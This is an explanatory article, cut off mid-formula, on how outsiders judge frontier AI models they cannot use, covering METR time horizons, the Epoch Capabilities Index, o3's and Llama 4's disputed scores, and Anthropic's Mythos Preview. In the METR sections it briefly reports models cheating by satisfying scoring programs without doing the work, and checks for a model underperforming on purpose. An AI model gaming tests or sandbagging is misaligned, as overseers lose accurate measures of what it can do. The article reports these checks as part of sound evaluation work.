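# Judging the capabilities of frontier AI models that the public cannot use, 2025–2026

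## Who can use which models, and how capability is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest ones in 2026. For some years outsiders could usually check what these companies announced about a model, because it went on sale soon afterwards and anyone could ask it the same questions. This became less dependable in 2025 and 2026, when the companies announced results from models that nobody outside the companies could use and sold others only to customers they chose.

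People outside the companies still need to judge how fast AI is improving. They rely on scores a company publishes, reports by the few testers it gives access to, model outputs that anyone can inspect (such as a mathematical proof), and sometimes figures that only the company can compute. What each source proves depends on who could use the model and how testers measure capability.

### Kinds of access

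An internal model is available only to its developer's staff and any testers the developer admits. A restricted release is available to selected customers or partners, but not to the public. A public model is available to anyone who signs up or pays. Most public models refuse some requests, but this makes little difference to measurements unless the safeguards block a whole field of work. Models with safeguards that broad belong in a separate class, "public with safeguards".

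Anthropic created the clearest example in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The two are the same model, according to *Behold Mythos!* in the AI newsletter The Batch, but Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on this one's answers). Fable 5 then either refuses the request or hands it to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testing Fable 5 on cybersecurity therefore reveals little about Mythos 5's ability in that field. Outside the blocked fields, the public model's performance is a good guide to the restricted model's. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that in the next pair, released in November 2026, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, and the restricted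 Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a limit that was harder to detect, because its safeguards lowered the quality of answers to requests that touched on building highly capable AI without telling the user. Anthropic ended these hidden reductions after developers objected. A tester who measured the model's AI research skill in those first days could have recorded a low score with no sign that the safeguards had caused it.

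Companies restrict access to models for several reasons. Anthropic says it restricts the Mythos models to prevent misuse, since their skill in cybersecurity and biology could help someone mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access, and Anthropic vets them. Google similarly limits a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model for defensive security work to customers on an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

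Other models are unfinished. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it had another model, good enough for a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, that would stay inside the company for months. Running cost can also matter. Anthropic's first restricted model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, sold for about four times the price of Opus 4.8, going by The Batch's comparisons, though price is only indirect evidence of cost. Competition is another motive, reflected in the classifier against distillation, since rivals could train their own models on any answers they collect. The decision is not always the company's. Anthropic had to take Mythos 5 offline for a time in 2026, and restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it.

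A company's motive for withholding a model affects how far to trust what it says about that model. A company that restricts a model as too dangerous has to describe it as very capable, which is also good advertising. The Batch noted that some observers suspected Anthropic of using such claims as advertising, although the newsletter itself thought the split between a full and a guarded version was reasonable.

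The table below lists some of the main releases. Google (2026) dates the general release of Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October in its API changelog. Gemini 4 Carbon changed access class within weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked it first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) when only selected users had access to it. By late November, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notices, pointed to a price list for it.

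| Date | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Public |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Public |
| July 2025 (announced) | Unnamed mathematics model | OpenAI | Internal |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Public |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Public |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Public |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Public |
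| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Public |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Restricted |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Public with safeguards |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Restricted; for a time unavailable |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Public |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Public |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive | Google | Restricted |
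| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Restricted at first |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Public with safeguards |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Restricted |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Public |

The dates in this table show when outsiders could use each model. The capability existed earlier, by weeks in some cases and many months in others, so a trend line through public release dates lags behind actual capability by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

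### What a tester needs

A sound measurement starts with the right snapshot, a version of the model saved during or after training. Snapshots with the same name can differ in ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, notes this distinction in its public list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which labels Anthropic's April model "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". A result for an early snapshot may not hold for the version that customers later got.

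Testers then have to get the model's best work out of it. This is called elicitation, and it includes choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget. METR first runs a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate test set. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a low score from a hurried test is weak evidence of low ability. Differences in elicitation also make comparisons between models less reliable. For example, Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 gives most results at each model's highest available effort setting, but a few at a lower one.

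The tasks should also be new to the model. A developer can train on a public benchmark, by accident or on purpose, and the score then measures memory. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. Its data show how hard it is to tell contamination from skill. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did far better with the public tasks included, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. METR had to ask Anthropic whether it had trained on them. Anthropic said it had not, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate because the model was generally good at this type of problem.

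The last item is a full count of attempts, including failures. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reader who saw only the successes would have thought the model was much stronger. METR runs each task six times independently, and several people then review runs in which the model may have cheated, for instance by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. Developers choose which results to announce, and they often announce an impressive result from an internal model without saying how many attempts failed.

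### Who does the testing

METR mostly tests public models, using the same interfaces as customers. It also tests some models before release, usually over a short period. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions to the GPT-5 evaluation. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the measured abilities were misleading. METR has since gone further at Anthropic, where it had high access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public, so its best-known chart leaves out internal models by design.

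Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, normally has no special access. It runs benchmarks on the models it can reach and collects results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Artificial Analysis also tests mainly models that are on sale, though it occasionally gets early access, as it did with Gemini 4 Carbon. It was able to rank Fable 5 within days of the launch, with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged requests, but The Batch found no independent evaluation of Mythos 5 at that time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It sometimes receives versions with the safeguards switched off, so it is one of the few outside testers that can measure the abilities safeguards hide.

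Everyone else has the system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests. Outsiders can audit that document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each is useful for only a few years, because models start near zero and improve until the benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that saturation often happens below 100%, because errors in a benchmark can put a "noise ceiling" on the best score anyone can reasonably expect.

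The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks, 41 at one count, into a single scale, so that a 2023 model and a 2026 model can have comparable values even if they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, starts from the idea that a score rises roughly in line with ability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard. In its current form Epoch AI gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

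σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, or ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between values are meaningful.

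WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a result, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

By the same formula, a difference of a few percentage points near the top of the scale can reflect a large difference in ability. The formula can be rearranged as α(C − D) = ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. When the score rises from 88% to 95%, α(C − D) rises from 1.99 to 2.94, or by about 0.95. A rise from 50% to 57% is also seven percentage points, but it increases α(C − D) only from 0 to 0.28. With ARC-AGI's slope, the first rise corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points and the second to about 1.3.

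That stretching also magnifies the effect of luck and answer-key errors on high scores. Suppose a model gets two more questions right on a 100-question benchmark for either reason. This adds 0.08 units if its score rises from 50% to 52%, but 0.53, more than six times as much, if it rises from 95% to 97%. Epoch's statistical model allows for this kind of noise, and Epoch gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would have no ECI until someone ran it on harder tests.

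*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a more basic criticism, comparing ECI with IQ and arguing that modelling assumptions determine the size of ECI's intervals. Epoch maintains that a ten-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but grants that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The criticism weakens claims about speed, such as "progress has doubled its pace", more than claims that one model outranks another.

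The source of the scores is a bigger worry for models the public cannot use. Epoch accepts that developers may report the benchmarks that flatter them, and it counters this with its own runs and independent leaderboards, but it cannot do so for a model it cannot run. Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch's scores. The two are easy to confuse, and one day after releasing the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the naming in one section to distinguish its "internal fork" from the public leaderboard. Internal benchmarks can be harder than public ones and so stay precise for longer, but nobody outside the company can rerun them.

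### The time horizon

METR measures capability in human working time rather than on an abstract scale. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself usually spends much less time on them.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues built the first version from 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password, took a person about a second, and the longest took around 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions, and the geometric mean of the successful times served as each task's length. The researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under those conditions. Each model made about eight attempts at every task, and a scoring program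 marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and β that best match the observed successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β close to 1, so the formula reduces to h/(h + t), and the model should succeed on about one in five four-hour tasks.

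Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon, because tasks that happen to suit AI raise every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later supported this view. When the calculation included the uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

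Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each multiple of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

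### When too few tasks are hard enough

Both measures locate a model by finding the region where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When few tasks fall in that region, the estimate is based on little data and depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why test designers cannot fully avoid this problem. Questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely, but only over a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

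METR had reached this limit by early 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, only five of which had human timings. The larger suite lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval widened again for Opus 4.6, released in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the 12 hours literally. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the 2019–2025 rate.

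The interval also extends much further above the estimate than below it. When a model passes most of the hardest tasks, testers can establish a minimum level of ability but have little evidence of its upper limit.

METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions shows how much the choice of curve matters. The note tests an altered record for Opus 4.6 in which the model succeeds at every task under 15 minutes. Although this performance is strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few odd failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the fitted curve. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Reasonable alternative methods mostly gave results inside the published interval, which is reassuring about METR's honesty but less so about the precision of the estimate. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements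 above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Other groups have since had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside attempt to measure what OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning, used 37 benchmarks. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. As a result, the fitted curve matched the data less closely, and the estimate for Astra was rough.

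Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow to make because someone has to spend days on each one to time it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a suite that includes much harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR also tested work that depends on judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails gives an upper bound on their capabilities, at least under the elicitation used, but it cannot rank them, because a wide range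 of abilities produces almost the same score near 0%, just as it does near 100% on a saturated task.

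## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: when the announced model was not the released one

OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the public could use it. On two benchmarks, its scores were far above those of any model then on sale. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, outside testers got much lower scores on both. Earlier that month, Meta had launched Llama 4 with a leaderboard score from a version it did not release.

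### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored under 2%, while o3 scored slightly over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration. On 18 April, Epoch published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%. In *OpenAI’s o3*, Crouse (2025) took the gap as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

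Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said in December that o3 reached the 25% score with aggressive computing settings, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reprinted. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch later found. OpenAI had therefore published a figure close to what customers would get, but drew attention to the higher one.

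The gap has several possible causes. One is that the released o3 was a different snapshot. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production model for cost and general usefulness, and that its results might therefore differ from those in the demonstration.

OpenAI may also have used more computing power per question. A model can reason for longer, or answer the same question many times and submit the most common answer, and a better scaffold helps it use the extra computing power. The best evidence for this explanation is the lower December score, which suggests that the preview itself scored only about 10% at more ordinary settings. If so, the change of snapshot may not have lowered o3's score on this test.

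The problems may have differed too. Epoch used a February 2025 set of 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used a November 2024 set of 180. This probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180, a model that solved those 45 and none of the other 110 would still have scored 15.5%.

Both percentages were less exact than they looked. Epoch found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

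### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and nearly all the solutions. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before the o3 presentation.

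The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not mention OpenAI. The version of 20 December acknowledged the company's support, but Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until critics raised the issue in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. In the comments, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called this a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

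OpenAI's access allowed it to run the test alone, so no outsider had checked the score when the company announced it. That access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The lower December score is some evidence that it did not, since a model that had memorised the solutions would hardly need so much computing to reproduce them.

Even without training on the problems, a company that holds the questions and answers can test every experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score. Several people in the discussion worried about this use. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, but outsiders cannot verify this.

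Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the questions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that the proper test was to give the model problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising them, but a company's staff could still work out the answers.

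### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Most people find them easy. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation ran the December test itself, so that score did not rely on OpenAI's own reporting. It published the preview's results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the released model's in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). All scores below are for ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set of 100 tasks.

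| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning | No valid score |

At the medium setting, the released model returned no answer on seven tasks, and ARC Prize marked these as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At the high setting, it returned answers on only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

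Both tests used the same set of problems, so the problems cannot explain this gap. But OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, which could also process images and was tuned for chat and other products. It also told ARC Prize that the released version offered less computing than the preview had used. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, the preview's two runs would have cost $26 and $4,560 per task. The more expensive run used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper one and scored 12 percentage points higher.

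The preview and released models also differed in training. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but did not train the released model on them directly. Those tasks are separate from the test tasks, so they exposed the preview to the format but not to the test answers. ARC Prize could not tell how much this training had helped, because it had no version of the preview trained without those tasks for comparison.

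The o3 preview's score was a sound measurement of what one expensive system could do. It did not predict well how the o3 released to customers in April would perform, but it did indicate where public models were heading. The highest scores listed on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page are now 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor on which the released o3 scored below 3%.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

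LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests, excluding ties.

In the launch post for Llama 4, Meta reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models. That rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

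The Decoder cautioned that many models had nearly equal ratings, so the drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference. The released Maverick scores 132 on Epoch's index, which does not use the LMArena vote. It ranked 15th of 101 models there when it came out, which is respectable but not second place.

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4. That version's answers were longer and livelier than the released model's, and used more emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on 8 April (Willison, 2025).

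Meta replied to the news site The Verge that it experiments with all sorts of versions and had optimised this one for chat. LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged. But Meta had not told readers that the rating was for a different model from the one they could download.

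Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a stronger admission in a Financial Times interview in January 2026. He said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found a company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had already found.

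### Choosing the best of many variants

Meta had tried many versions before it published a rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled LMArena contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Companies could enter models under anonymous labels, see the ratings privately and withdraw any model they chose. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard.

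Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1400. After a limited number of votes, each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, so luck puts some above 1400 and others below. The highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors too high, which lets the company publish a rating of about 1420 for a model whose true rating is 1400. The average gain is about 15 points with ten variants and about 6 with two.

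In practice the variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings average 1400, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Measurement error of 10 points raises the standard deviation of the measured ratings to √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best of 27 variants will show about 1445. On average, 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%, of that 45-point lead is real, so the variant's true rating is about 1436. The other 9 points would disappear in a new round of votes. If the company publishes the 1445 score but releases an average variant, customers get a model with a true rating of 1400.

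Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only the higher number. LMArena argued more convincingly that the effect was small. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would inflate the best rating by only about 11 points, and that the inflation would fade as new votes came in. By the reasoning above, 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points.

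In the paper's simulation, 20 variants raised the top rating by about 50 points. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that this number depended entirely on how much spread the researchers had assumed, and that they had mixed luck with real differences between variants. LMArena also argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The numerical example supports LMArena on this point, since most of the winner's lead in it is real. But that lead reflects only what LMArena's voters prefer, and the Maverick case suggests that a company can win their votes with long answers and emoji.

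LMArena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, although it had failed to do so with Maverick a few weeks earlier. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, argued that this reply missed the main point and asked LMArena to disclose how many variants each company had tested and their scores.

### What testers changed

LMArena's first new rules were modest. From May 2025 it marked a rating as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and removed the mark after 2,000 new votes. By April 2026 the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* was stricter. A company that wants a public rating shortly before a release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it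 can retest it. Any rating based on pre-release votes stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

These rules address Meta's substitution and most of the luck, but not Willison's request. Singh and colleagues had recommended a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple variants, shares their results only with the company, and does not require anyone to publish how many were tested.

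Other testers now report test conditions more fully. Since the o3 preview, ARC Prize has required a measure of efficiency, such as cost, alongside each score. Epoch AI publishes its FrontierMath prompt and its limit of one million tokens (short pieces of text) per question. It also uses consistent settings across models in the tests it runs itself.

Companies' own launch figures should still be read with care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post (Fortune, 2026). The score shown for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day. OpenAI said such adjustments between draft and final version were normal. This time readers could compare Astra's score with an outside figure. ARC Prize had measured 99.9%, though only with a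 particularly powerful set-up.

### Questions to ask of a pre-release score

- Has the company committed itself to releasing the same snapshot? A shared name is not enough, as o3 showed.
- How much computing did the model use per question, and what did it score at the settings customers will get? If a company gives two figures, the lower one may be the better forecast of the product.
- Which version of the benchmark did the company use, and had it seen the questions or answers?
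- Did it train the model on similar tasks?
- How many variants and settings did it try before choosing this result, and did anyone test the chosen one again on new questions or votes?
- Who ran the test, and will outsiders be able to repeat it once the model is public?

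## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability jump reported for a restricted model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card of about 245 pages, its first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Only a limited number of organisations that maintain important software got access, and they could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. The terms did not allow them to check its scores in mathematics, science or general programming. The *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and placed the new model above the company's earlier trend.

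### Scores against the best public models

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview itself, mostly using the highest effort setting and averaging scores over five attempts. It took nearly all its scores for rival models from their developers' system cards or public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 93.9% | – | 80.6% | 80.8% |
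| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software fixes | 77.8% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 82% | 75.1% | 68.5% | 65.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| USAMO 2026 | Olympiad proofs | 97.6% | 95.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 56.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 64.7% | 52.1% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
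| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 79.6% | 75.0% | – | 72.7% |

The size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on the benchmark and the model it is compared with. On the olympiad, it beat Opus 4.6 by 55 percentage points but GPT-5.4 by only 2.4, so OpenAI had already achieved most of that gain. On SWE-bench Pro, it led every rival by at least 20 points.

Differences in set-up account for some of the gaps. OpenAI used its own specialised software to get GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench score of 75.1%. The model scored 68.3% when Anthropic ran it under the standard limits. Anthropic also ran both models on a corrected version of the benchmark that allowed about four times as much time per task. Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3%, which widened Mythos Preview's lead from 7 points to 17.

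The olympiad result has a different weakness, because Mythos Preview was one of the three AI models that graded the proofs, along with Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Anthropic counted the lowest of the three grades, and Gemini, the only outside judge, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Anthropic's procedure also gave Opus 4.6 a slightly lower score than the 47.0% it had received from MathArena, an independent testing project.

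### Memorised answers and saturated tests

The olympiad took place in late March, after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data, so the model cannot have memorised its solutions. Memorisation is a greater risk with the SWE-bench tests, because their problems come from public software projects and a model may have seen the original fixes in training.

SWE-bench Verified has another defect. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems in February 2026 and found 82 flawed. In some, the scoring program requires a function name that the task description doesn't give. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and public models had stayed near 80% for almost a year. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed more than 50 of the flawed ones. The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, which tested Anthropic's claims against public data, argued that this is hard to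 reconcile with the company's view that memorisation was not the main cause of the gain.

Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. Anthropic then rescored the models without the suspect problems. At a strict setting, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

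This check depends on estimates that *How good is Mythos?* found reasons to doubt. The estimates implied more memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, although Pro's makers designed it to resist contamination. The results chart also implied a score of about 85% on Pro, while the main table gave 77.8%. The Verified score is probably best ignored. The lead on Pro looks too large for memorisation alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

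Anthropic disclosed more about other tests. It found that most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in its training data. It altered 100 of them so that the answers changed, and Mythos Preview did slightly better on the new versions. Anthropic left out a similar benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not make equivalent variants. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the model answered 24% of questions with no web access and its thinking mode off. It had worked out the answer in some long responses, so Anthropic considered the 15.1% success rate on short responses a better upper limit on memorisation.

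Saturation also limited how much the tests could show. The top two scores on GPQA Diamond differed by 0.2 points. Like the models just before it, Mythos Preview passed human-level thresholds on nearly all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, and Anthropic stopped treating those tasks as evidence that a model fell short.

### How Anthropic measured the change of pace

Anthropic combined these and many other results in the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models had scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic had little data for putting the two groups of scores on the same scale.

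Anthropic next isolated its own progress by keeping the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and dropping any model that had not set a new company record. It plotted the remaining points, fewer than ten, by date. For each of the three models before Mythos Preview, it used that model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

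The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this spread. Suppose the breakpoint model was exactly on the old trend, and a new model arrives w months later with a lead of L months over that trend. It has made w + L months of progress in w months, so the ratio of slopes is

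(w + L)/w = 1 + L/w.

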